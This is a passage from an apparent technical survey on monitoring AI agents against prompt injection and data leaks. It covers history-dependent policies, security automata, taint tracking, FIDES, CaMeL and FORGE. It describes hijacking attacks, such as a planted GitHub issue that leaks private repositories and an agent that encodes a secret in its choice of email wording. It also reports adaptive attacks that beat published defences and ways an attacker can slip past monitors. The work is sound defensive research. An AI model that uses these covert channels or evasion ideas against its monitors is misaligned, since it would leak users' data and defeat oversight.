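The issue supplied the untrusted content, the private repositories supplied the secrets, and the pull request was the sink. A programmer might want the agent to make any one of these calls. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. It also says that the connector's code had no flaw, so GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible against what was then a new model, but a single staged case doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

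Invariant Labs proposes a history-dependent rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. The monitor compares each call with earlier ones and blocks it if the repository differs. In the demonstration, the monitor would have let the agent open the public repository and then refused the private ones. An access token restricted to the public repository would also have stopped the leak, without a record of earlier calls, but someone would have had to choose the repository before the session began. The proposed rule lets the user start with any repository.

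Invariant Labs' claim that the rule keeps the agent fully functional "within authorized boundaries" is somewhat overstated, since a programmer may have good reason to copy a fix from one project to another. The rule also does not prevent every attack, because a planted issue could still lead the agent to add a security hole to the repository where it is already working.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

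The probability f is the easiest factor in the product to test. In a public competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final message. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

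Unlike most real attackers, the participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They tested models from 2025, most of them with reasoning switched off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, so these rates come from an early round.

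A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5 per cent, 100 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, chance of at least one success. At 8.5 per cent, ten attempts have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and some are more skilled than others. But in the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

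Fu and colleagues report a much higher rate than the competition's 3.2 per cent. In one of their tests, instructions planted in tool results achieved the attacker's goal in 66.5 per cent of 200 tasks. An automated attacker had repeatedly revised each attack against three models, and they kept the version that worked best, so their figure is closer to the success rate of a finished attack. The competition's rate includes every failed draft, which makes it closer to the success rate of a single try.

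Published defences may lower f by less than their developers claim. According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attacks adapted to each one. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. One defence, MELON, stopped every attack in a fixed set but failed against 89 per cent of the automated adaptive ones.

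There is less evidence about i, the probability that planted instructions are present at all. McKerchar cites an April 2026 study in which Google found planted instructions on public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempts at data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure doesn't give the share of pages that threaten an agent. McKerchar adds that the best-known attacks are still researchers' demonstrations. A company that attracts determined attackers should assume a higher i than the average for the web.

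### When earlier reads do not matter

A company has several ways to keep earlier reads from affecting the risk of leaks and hijacking, so that a memoryless check is enough for these two risks.

One defense is to give the agent no sink, meaning no tool that can send data to an outsider or change anything outside the session. An agent that can only read and answer its user can do neither, although planted text may still make its answer wrong. Sinks are easy to overlook. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but the request sends the page's address to a server, and a hijacked agent can write a secret into that address. Willison also counts loading an image and giving the user a link to click as ways to leak data. Meta suggests letting a travel assistant request only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself.

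Another is to fix both the recipients and the contents of outgoing calls. If an agent can send only a standard reminder to a customer's registered address, nothing it has read can change the message. Fixing the recipient alone isn't enough, as the vendor example shows. The agent must also have no choice of wording, because a choice between two standard messages can carry one bit of information. Twenty such messages can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to leak any six-digit code. A cap on the number of messages would reduce this leak, but the monitor would have to keep a count, which is a small piece of history.

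A company can also give each read a fresh context. If the agent reads the vendor's document in one session and the procurement file in another, the planted instructions and the secret are never in the same context. This works only if nothing carries over between sessions. McKerchar points out that planted instructions normally disappear when the session ends, but return in every later session if the agent writes them into long-term memory. Summaries can also carry them over. In October 2025, Willison published a quotation warning that a summary of a conversation includes the injection. Separate contexts also don't prevent accidents, since an agent that has read only the procurement file can still send its contents to the wrong person.

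The last option is to withhold private data, untrusted content or outgoing calls for the whole session. Removing any one of these is enough to prevent theft. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials and so cannot open the user's accounts. Removing untrusted content doesn't prevent accidental leaks, so a company that worries about those has to remove the private data or the outgoing calls. It also has to check that the capability stays absent, because, as OpenAI notes, an update can add a write action or a new destination to a connector that used to be read-only.

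## How much of the history a policy has to keep

A monitor that stores the whole session can apply any history-dependent rule, but the record grows with every step and much of it may never affect a verdict. The rule determines how much the monitor can safely discard.

### When two histories can share a state

A monitor must distinguish two histories if the policy would give different verdicts on the same call after each, either immediately or after the same later events. Otherwise, the monitor can treat them as one.

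More formally, call histories h and h′ equivalent when, for every sequence u of further events, the policy allows u after h if and only if it allows u after h′. This sorts all possible histories into groups, and the number of groups is the smallest number of states a monitor needs to apply the policy exactly. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

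A monitor needs at least one state per group. With fewer, it must give the same state to two histories from different groups. Some continuation should pass after one history and fail after the other, but the monitor starts from the same state and receives the same events, so it gives the same verdicts and gets one of them wrong. One state per group is also enough. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same event follows each, so the monitor can work out its next state from its present state and the new event alone.

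Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, apply this test to the histories of language-model agents. Their aim is to sample complete runs that obey a set of rules without distorting the model's relative preferences among those runs. An older method, CARS, records dead ends, meaning beginnings from which no valid run can follow, and avoids them in later attempts. It files each dead end under the exact history, however, so it may have to rediscover the same dead end after a slightly different history. Stateful CARS files dead ends under a summary φ(h) of the history. The summary must be "validity-preserving", which means that

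φ(h) = φ(h′) implies L(h) = L(h′),

where L(h) is the set of continuations that can still lead to a valid run after h. The full history always meets this condition, and the coarsest summary that meets it is the grouping given by the equivalence test.

Shihab and colleagues give a condition that a designer can check one step at a time, since a long session has too many possible continuations to check individually. If two histories share a summary, either both runs must have ended or neither may have. If both have ended, they must be both valid or both invalid. If neither has ended, each possible next action must lead both to the same new summary. Working backwards from the last step shows that any summary meeting this condition is validity-preserving.

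A policy's summary of the history has to include the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves. In Shihab and colleagues' test environment, an agent can probe a record to learn whether it belongs to the user. Two runs may contain the same probe and differ only in the answer, which determines which later actions are valid.

The method matched the correct distribution almost exactly on workflows small enough to enumerate, but it saved no work overall. A version of ordinary CARS that included the agent's observations needed about 6 per cent fewer steps than the method did. The paper is therefore more useful for its definition than as evidence that compact summaries make agents faster.

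It also shows that if a summary wrongly rules out some valid runs, the error in the resulting distribution equals those runs' share of the valid probability. A monitor makes a similar error when it merges histories it should keep separate.

### Three rules and the memory they need

The earlier rule "no email to outsiders after both an untrusted and a confidential read" needs two bits of state because the monitor must distinguish four groups of histories: neither read, untrusted only, confidential only, and both. Emails are allowed in the first three, but one bit recording whether both reads have happened is not enough. Suppose one agent has read a web page and another has read nothing. Each then opens a confidential file and emails an outsider. The monitor must block the first agent's email and allow the second's, so it must have stored the difference before either agent opened the file.

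Counting how many kinds of read have occurred doesn't work either. The count is 1 whether the agent has made only untrusted reads or only confidential ones, but a further confidential read completes the forbidden pair only in the first case. The monitor therefore needs both bits to distinguish all four states. It can discard the order, number and contents of the reads, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of reads. One bit is enough if the agent's only source is an inbox that counts as both untrusted and confidential, because neither kind of read can then occur without the other.

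The rule "at most 500 dollars per session" needs a running total. If payments are in whole dollars, the total can take 501 values, from 0 to 500. The monitor must distinguish all of them, because if two sessions have totals s and t, with s smaller, a further payment of 500 − s brings the first exactly to the limit but puts the second over it. The total fits in nine bits, or 16 if the monitor counts cents. The monitor doesn't need to store who received the money or how many payments were made. A limit of 500 dollars per payee would require a separate total for each payee, or 90 bits for ten payees if payments are in whole dollars.

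The third rule is "send only to addresses that an earlier lookup returned". To enforce it, the monitor has to store the returned addresses. If lookups in two sessions have returned different sets of addresses, some address is in only one of the sets, and an email to it should be allowed in that session and blocked in the other. With n possible addresses there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the histories fall into 2ⁿ groups and the monitor needs a state for each. Twenty addresses require more than a million states. If the number of possible addresses is unlimited, no fixed number of states is enough.

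A monitor with only k bits of memory cannot tell apart all the possible subsets of k + 1 addresses. In practice it can keep a growing list, since a thousand addresses of 30 characters take up only about 30 kilobytes. The payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested is of this kind.

### Access that depends on earlier access

Researchers studied such rules decades before language models could call tools. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule from finance that a market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitors. The policy groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, with banks in one class and oil companies in another. An analyst may choose any one company in each class, but may not then open the files of the others in that class. After opening Oil Company A's files, an analyst may still open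 Bank A's but not Oil Company B's.

Brewer and Nash record who has opened what in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. The equivalence test shows that the rule for opening files needs less than that. The monitor only needs to record which company, if any, the analyst has chosen in each class. With three classes of three companies, each class has four possible entries (one of the three companies or none), which makes 4³ = 64 states per analyst, however many files there are. The order in which the analyst opened the oil company's files and the bank's makes no difference.

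Brewer and Nash contrasted their policy with the Bell–LaPadula model, which was then standard in military systems and gave each person a clearance in advance. To imitate the Chinese Wall in that model, a firm could assign each analyst one of the 27 permitted combinations of companies before work began. This would keep competitors' secrets apart but remove the analyst's freedom to choose. If an analyst fell ill, the firm also could not tell whether a colleague could safely take over, because the model keeps no record of which files the colleague has already opened. A company that deploys an agent has much the same choice between limiting the agent's tools before a session and tracking what the agent reads.

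A policy that remembers only what each person has read can still allow leaks. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second can read a competitor's secrets without breaking the access rule. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that analysts may write to a company's files only if they cannot read confidential data about any other company. Two agent sessions that share a document can leak data in the same way, and a monitor that keeps a separate state for each session would miss the leak.

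Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998), applied a similar idea to programs that a web browser downloads and runs. Browsers at the time decided whether to trust such a program by where it came from or who had signed it, but Edjlali and colleagues wanted to judge it by what it had done. Under one of their rules, a program may open local files as long as it has not opened a network connection, and may open a connection as long as it has not opened a local file. This stops a program from reading a file and sending the contents away, no matter who wrote the program.

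Two yes-or-no values summarise the history for this rule. Only three of the four combinations can occur, because the rule prevents the fourth. Edjlali and colleagues needed summaries this small because common Java programs crossed between protection domains roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time, and searching a log each time would have been too slow. Speed matters less for agents, which make far fewer tool calls, but a short summary is still easier to inspect than a long log.

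Other rules in the same paper require the monitor to store different information. To stop a program from flooding its home site with connections, the monitor stores the time of the last connection. To protect hospital patients' privacy, it records which of two tables a program has opened. One table lists medical procedures by date and the other lists patients with the date of their last visit, so a program that read both could work out who had received which treatment. An attacker could divide the work among several programs, each of which obeys the rules, so Edjlali and colleagues wanted the history to outlast any single program.

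### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider gave these monitors a general form, the security automaton, which has a set of states, one or more of them starting states, and transitions that specify which events may occur in each state and which state follows. If the current state has no transition for the next event, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's first example is the rule "no Send after FileRead", which needs two states. The starting state allows every event, and reading a file leads to the second state, which allows every event except sending. Sapien, the system described by Tiffany and colleagues, uses an automaton to control agents.

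Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a run and stop it. Such a monitor observes a single run, so its rule must judge each run separately. It also has no information about future events, so it must stop a run as soon as the run becomes unacceptable, even if a later event might have made it acceptable, because the run could end before that event. Finally, the monitor must reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions describe a safety property, a rule whose every violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone by later events.

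"The agent must tell the customer about every refund" is not a safety property. If the agent has made a refund without sending a message, it may still send one later, so the monitor can never declare the rule broken. The monitor can instead enforce "after a refund, do nothing else until you have told the customer". In Schneider's example, a seller has received a payment. An automaton can forbid every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver.

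The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file is broken at an identifiable moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit.

Schneider allowed automata to have infinitely many states, which some safety properties require. His example is a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values. He expected real policies to need only modest storage. The three rules for agents are consistent with this, since even the address list stays small in an ordinary session.

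Several rules can also run at the same time. An event passes only if every automaton allows it, and the combined state is the list of their individual states. The two-bit rule on reads and the 500-dollar limit together have 4 × 501 = 2,004 states, which fit in 11 bits. Adding a rule multiplies the number of states but only adds to the number of bits, so a company can enforce many small rules with little memory.

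### Keeping the events but not their order

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) asked what a monitor loses if it keeps only part of the record. His "shallow history" is the set of events the monitor has allowed so far, without their order. This is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall and Edjlali and colleagues' rules, which sort programs into browsers, editors and shells by what they do. It is also enough for an older integrity rule, the low-water-mark policy, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data may no longer write to more trustworthy files.

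A shallow history, which records the set of past events but not their order, isn't enough to enforce every policy. Fong's counterexample has four events and permits only two complete sequences, abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. The shallow history is {a, b} after both ab and ba, so the monitor must allow c next to permit the first sequence and d next to permit the second. It therefore also allows abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

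Programming agents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent may publish code only if it has run the tests since its last edit. A monitor that keeps every past event in a set cannot enforce this rule, because the set {edit, test} is the same whichever came first. Fong's remedy is to let the monitor delete events from the set. If each edit deletes "test", the monitor can enforce the rule by allowing the agent to publish only while "test" is present.

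A shallow history also can't enforce the 500-dollar limit, because it is a set and doesn't record repetitions. Five identical payments of 200 dollars to the same supplier would leave the same set as one. Fong points out that this result depends on what counts as an event. If each event includes its position in the sequence, the five payments are five different events, and the set contains the full history.

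Fong arranges these kinds of memory in a lattice, with single-state monitors, which he calls memoryless, at the bottom and monitors that keep everything at the top. A summary that distinguishes more histories can enforce more policies, but some summaries are not comparable. Java's stack inspection, for example, grants rights according to which functions are currently running and forgets a function once it has finished. It can enforce "no b while a is running" but not "no b once a has occurred", while a shallow history can enforce the second but not the first. A monitor can enforce a rule only if its stored data separates the histories that the rule distinguishes, so comparing how much data two monitors store doesn't establish which is more capable.

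### Changing a run instead of stopping it

Agent monitors usually let the session continue after a block. Schneider considered monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can try another step, and concluded that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) later gave the monitor more control. An edit automaton can end a run, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action. The journal version, *Edit automata* (2005), characterises the policies that each type of automaton can enforce.

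A monitor that can add calls or hold them back can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as a rule that the agent must tell the customer about every refund. The monitor could send the message itself, or it could hold back the refund until the agent asks to send the message and then carry out both. If it holds back the refund, its state has to include the whole pending call, with its arguments, so that it can execute the call later.

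Holding calls back is harder with agents than with ordinary event streams because each tool call returns a result that the agent may need for its next step. If the monitor holds a refund until the agent writes to the customer, but the agent waits for the refund's confirmation number before writing, neither call will happen. The monitor can avoid this deadlock by inserting the message itself, but it then has to write to customers correctly without the agent's help.

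### What no single history can settle

Some security goals depend on what an agent would have done in runs that never took place. Suppose a hijacked purchasing agent writes to a vendor, "We will reply on Tuesday" if the buyer's price limit is above one million and "We will reply on Wednesday" if it is not. Each email looks harmless, and neither contains anything from the procurement file. Whichever email the agent sends still leaks information about the limit, because the agent would have sent the other one if the limit had been on the other side of that threshold.

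The strict definition of secrecy, noninterference, covers this case. It requires that if you change only the secret, outsiders observe the same thing. Since a language model's output varies from run to run, *PACE* compares probability distributions. In simplified form, for every context c and any two secrets s₀ and s₁, the condition is

d(Out(c, s₀), Out(c, s₁)) ≤ δ.

Here, Out is the distribution of everything that leaves the session, d measures the distance between two distributions, and δ is the largest difference the company tolerates. The definition covers paraphrases and encoded text because it doesn't depend on a message's wording or encoding.

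Clarkson and Schneider (2010) developed the theory of hyperproperties, which are conditions on whole sets of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so a monitor that observes only one run can't check it directly. A company could rerun the agent with a different secret, but a few repetitions would not be enough to compare the two distributions, and each run might send real emails or move real money.

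Blocking calls can create a leak. Schneider notes that removing runs never violates a safety property but may violate a rule about information flow. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to email "yes" or "no" to an outsider. The email reveals nothing about a secret that is also "yes" or "no". But if a monitor blocks any email containing the secret and the outsider receives "yes", the secret must be "no".

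Monitors that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter safety property instead, which rules out some harmless behaviour along with the leak. For example, "No Send after FileRead" stops an agent that would have copied the file into an email, but also one that would have written about something else. Taint tracking, which labels data by its origin, is a more selective substitute.

*PACE* shows that the evidence available before an agent acts can be insufficient. It describes a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions for an agent, whose code always emails whatever text the model supplies. A benign version tells the model to use a fixed template, while a malicious version tells it to copy a password from its context. A reviewer who examines only the code must give both the same verdict. Just before the email is sent, a monitor can also use the actual text, the record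 of what the agent has read and the user's request. *PACE* checks at that point, but it blocks only the paths from secrets to outputs that its records represent. It uses noninterference as a "yardstick" and does not claim to achieve it.

A limit on the probability of harm can also make a decision depend on history. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, monitors that use a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. Suppose a company accepts a 1 per cent chance of a leak per session, and two calls each carry a risk of 0.6 per cent. Either call alone is acceptable, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent. Whether the monitor can allow the second call therefore depends on whether the agent made the first, even if the monitor can see everything about the present situation.

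Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that remembers the first call, can both keep every agent within a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. In their example, the limit is 50 per cent. The agent ends up in one of two situations with equal probability, and in each it can take an action that is certain to cause harm. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one situation stays within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both always causes harm. A shield in the first situation can't observe what the agent would have done in the second, so allowing the action may break the limit and blocking it may interfere with an agent that was within the limit.

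A shield must therefore assume something about the situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about them, and in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield, which allows no added risk. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those situations, and it adds up the risk the agent has taken on the path so far. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

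### When the monitor cannot see the relevant fact

The most important fact about an agent may be whether it has been hijacked, meaning that it is following planted instructions. The monitor can't observe this. It can record that the agent read a web page and then opened an unexpected file, but an agent that hasn't been hijacked sometimes does that too. So a rule such as "block every email from a hijacked agent" can't rely on a stored bit for whether the agent has been hijacked. The best available substitute is the probability that it has been, given the history.

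Let b be that probability. When the monitor observes a new event, let p be the probability of the event if the agent is hijacked, and q its probability if the agent is not. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

b′ = bp / (bp + (1 − b)q).

For example, suppose b is 0.1 per cent after the agent has read a web page, using the earlier invented figures of a 5 per cent chance of planted instructions and a 2 per cent chance that the agent follows them. The agent then opens a confidential file unrelated to its task. If hijacked agents do this 90 per cent of the time and honest ones 3 per cent of the time, b rises to 2.9 per cent. Next, the agent tries to email someone the user never mentioned. If hijacked agents do this 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 2 per cent, b rises to 55 per cent. Another untrusted read would increase b further, because it could hijack an agent that is still honest.

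The counterpart of the equivalence test here is that two histories can share a state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. If future events depend only on whether the agent is hijacked and on facts the monitor can observe, then b and those facts are a sufficient summary of the history. The monitor can discard the record of which suspicious steps produced the 55 per cent. It must still keep the visible facts, such as whether a secret is in the context, because a hijacked agent with nothing to steal poses a different risk.

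Since b can take any value between 0 and 1, a monitor with a fixed amount of memory has to round it. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent can be dangerous, because it turns 0.1 per cent into zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so no later evidence could change the monitor's estimate. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem because it keeps small probabilities distinct.

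The assumption about future events is strong because a language model chooses its next step from its whole context. Shihab and colleagues' sampler likewise uses a short summary to determine which continuations are valid, but it uses the complete history to calculate how likely the model is to choose each one. A monitor that predicts behaviour from b and a few facts therefore only approximates it. The monitor also needs estimates of p and q, perhaps from a Markov chain fitted to recorded sessions. An attacker who knows those estimates can choose steps that honest agents often take.

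## Tracking where data came from

A monitor can record what an agent has received and where each item came from, even though it can't observe whether planted text has hijacked the agent. Security engineers call this taint tracking or, more generally, information-flow control. The monitor labels data when it enters the session, carries the label along as the agent uses the data, and checks the label when the agent tries to send something out.

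### Labels and how they combine

A taint label usually has two parts. The integrity part records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the confidentiality part records who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which integrity is either trusted or untrusted and confidentiality is either public or secret.

The starting label on a piece of data depends on its source. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) treat results from a company database search as trusted and confidential, and results from a web search as untrusted and public. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result takes the most restrictive value for both trust and confidentiality. Text that draws on both searches is therefore untrusted and confidential.

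The confidentiality part can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. The integrity part can list everyone who might have written the data. Combining two documents then merges the lists, because anyone on either list could have influenced the result.

Denning's lattice model (1976) gives these rules a common form. In a lattice, labels have an order from less to more restrictive, and any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If ⊔ stands for the join, data derived from x₁, …, xₙ has the label

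ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ).

The older high-water-mark rule keeps one label for a whole session and only ever raises it. If z is the session's label and e is a newly arrived result, the update is

z ← z ⊔ ℓ(e).

With two-valued labels, this takes the same two bits as the earlier rule on untrusted and confidential reads. The low-water-mark policy that Fong discussed applies the high-water-mark idea to integrity.

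Costa and colleagues apply two tests at the sink. A call with consequences may go ahead only if its label is trusted, and data may leave only if all its recipients are permitted readers. The first test stops untrusted text from triggering the call. Under the second, untrusted text can still trigger a call, but the data can go only to recipients who are already allowed to read it.

### The vendor's document, with labels

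In the first vendor session, a monitor with one label for the session would record the following:

| Event | Label of the new data | Session label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Vendor's document arrives | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Procurement file arrives | trusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

The email to the vendor fails both tests, so the monitor blocks the leak. In the second session, the agent opens the vendor's public price list instead of the procurement file, and the session label stays at "untrusted, public". The email now passes the confidentiality test but still fails the integrity test, so the monitor blocks a harmless message. Blocking harmless calls because the session has a restrictive label is called over-tainting.

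The looser rule from earlier, which Palumbo and colleagues also use, blocks external email only after the agent has read both untrusted and confidential data, so it would allow the second email. But it would also let a hijacked agent with no secrets in its context accept a bad offer on the company's behalf. And it would still block harmless emails in any session where the agent had read both kinds of data.

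### One label for the whole session

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, use a single session label in their Dynamic Security Control Compositor. (Chris Schneider, the first author, is not the Schneider who introduced security automata.) They take the idea of ordered labels from the Bell–LaPadula model and use four levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. A separate flag forbids sending data outside the company. When the agent opens a resource with level Cᵣ and flag φᵣ, the session's level C and flag φ change as follows:

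C ← max(C, Cᵣ), φ ← max(φ, φᵣ).

Neither value can fall during the session. If the flag is set and the agent requests a tool that sends data out, the monitor ends the session. In the vendor example, this would stop the leak only if the company had attached the flag to the procurement file, because the runtime checks don't react to the level alone. The compositor has no integrity label, so it would allow the harmless email in the second session, but it also wouldn't stop planted text from causing harm that involves no protected data.

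The compositor also checks the agent's tools before the session starts. Each tool's policy sets the highest level of data it handles, whether that data may leave, and which networks the tool may run on. The compositor combines these policies by taking the strictest value of each item, and blocks the session from starting if the tools are incompatible. It has to check all the tools together because three tools may have no network in common even though each pair shares one.

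Of the two modes, clearance mode is the default and requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive level in the set. Taint mode drops this requirement but still blocks combinations of sensitive data and tools that send data out. Schneider and colleagues tested all combinations of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools. Clearance mode blocked 79.2 per cent of pairs and 95.5 per cent of triples, while taint mode blocked 42.5 and 60.5 per cent.

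These shares count all possible combinations, whether or not anyone wants to use them, and they depend on how the company labels its tools. But the catalogue includes the tools of a typical coding agent, so it gives some idea of how much each mode would restrict useful work. Reading files is labelled Confidential, keeping a to-do list is Internal and running shell commands is Restricted. Clearance mode doesn't allow any two of these in the same session. Taint mode allows all three together but doesn't allow an agent that reads files to search the web. The email tool is incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so the purchasing agent could never start work.

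Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the runtime checks on three scenarios but did not measure attack success, completed tasks or overhead. None of the three sessions should have started under the paper's own composition rules, because each combines access to internal data with a tool that sends data out. The runtime checks would therefore matter mainly to a company that loosens or skips those rules.

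They defend the strictness by arguing that a company can correct a wrongly blocked session but can't undo a leak. This is a good reason to treat leaks as far worse than wrong blocks, but the number of wrong blocks still matters, particularly if the default setting rules out most ordinary work.

### One label per value

A session label becomes restrictive because the model reads restrictive data. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern to avoid this. One model plans the work and calls the tools, while a second, isolated model with no tools reads the untrusted text for it. The monitor can then label each piece of data separately while the planner's context remains trusted.

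CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), uses this pattern. It plans from the user's request before it processes untrusted data, so planted text can affect the values in the plan but can't add steps to it. This prevents the vendor's document from sending the agent to the procurement file. Planning in advance also makes the second vendor session difficult, because the plan would include the price list only if the planner had expected the document to refer to it.

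FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, chooses each step as it runs. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of the planner's context. If adding the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, and FIDES inserts the contents just before the call.

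Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An ordinary agent would have the untrusted emails in its context when it chose to send the message. With FIDES, the isolated model writes the summary into a second variable, and the planner sends that variable without reading it. The policy can require that the choice of tool and recipient be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the message. Instructions planted in the emails may still distort the summary, but they can't change who receives it.

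Sometimes the planner can't choose its next call without information from a text, as when a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list. The planner can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted, or query the isolated model for an answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. Software enforces the format, and FIDES includes it in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit, and reject an untrusted paragraph.

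A short answer can still do a lot of harm. In the second vendor session, the planner might ask whether the terms are in the document, the price list or the procurement file. If it asked the same question in the first session, the planted text could make the isolated model choose the procurement file, which would be enough to start the leak. The confidentiality test would still stop the email, because the vendor isn't permitted to read the file.

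Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks off, all the planners were vulnerable, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables was not enough protection by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks off, the mechanisms FIDES adds reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. Both models are now old, and the better result with o1 suggests that the effect on task completion depends partly on how well a model handles variables. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

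Under FIDES, an outsider who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secrets that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because the stricter standard, noninterference, would essentially ban any call with publicly visible effects after a call that might have read a secret.

### A graph of possible influence

A label records that untrusted data may have influenced a call, but not how. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues first presented in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, keeps a provenance graph. Its nodes are events such as messages, tool calls and results, and its edges run from each event to the later ones it may have influenced.

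The policy derives labels from this graph with rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Two rules define taint:

- An event is tainted if it brings in untrusted data.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.

The second rule is recursive, so taint can pass through any number of intermediate steps. Another pair of rules tracks secrets the same way, and a final rule blocks an external email that is both tainted and secret. In the vendor example, the email depends on both the document and the procurement file, so FORGE blocks it. Datalog suits a check before each call because evaluating it on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single result.

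FORGE uses a happens-before relation to decide which events may have influenced which others. The relation is modelled on one that Lamport defined for distributed computer systems in 1978. One event happens before another if the same participant produced both and produced it first, if the participant that produced the second had already received the first as a message, or if the first is a tool call and the second is its result. The relation also holds between events connected by a chain of these links. Two events with no chain between them are concurrent, whatever their timestamps.

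This matters when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads a vendor's document while another reads the procurement file and emails the company's outside auditor. A single log might list both reads before the email, so a rule based on the log would block the email as though the second agent had read both. The graph has no path from the vendor's document to the email, so the email can pass. Keeping a separate log for each agent would cause the opposite mistake. If the second agent sent the procurement figures to the first, the first agent's log would contain no confidential read, but the graph would connect that agent's next email to the file.

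The graph helps less when there is only one agent. FORGE assumes that everything a model writes depends on every message in its context, so if an agent keeps its whole history in context, these taint rules mark the same calls as a single session label would. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) argues that the record should include blocked calls too, because a denial can reveal information that the agent later passes on.

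Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on the scenario in which GPT-4.1-mini, protected only by a prompt, had leaked merger plans in all five trials. None of the three FORGE configurations they tested allowed a leak, and the agent completed the harmless version of the task every time. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent kept working after being blocked.

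A second test used five cooperating agents that assess the side effects of drugs. Over 15 trials, they made 40 unapproved queries to a US drug database without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. In a customer-service test with 32 agents running at once, the policy check itself took a median of less than a millisecond.

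### FORGE and FIDES on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues claim that FORGE matches the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo while completing far more tasks. They tested AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent against one of the benchmark's own attacks in five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. FORGE enforced either the FIDES policy (the two tests described earlier) or the researchers' own provenance policy.

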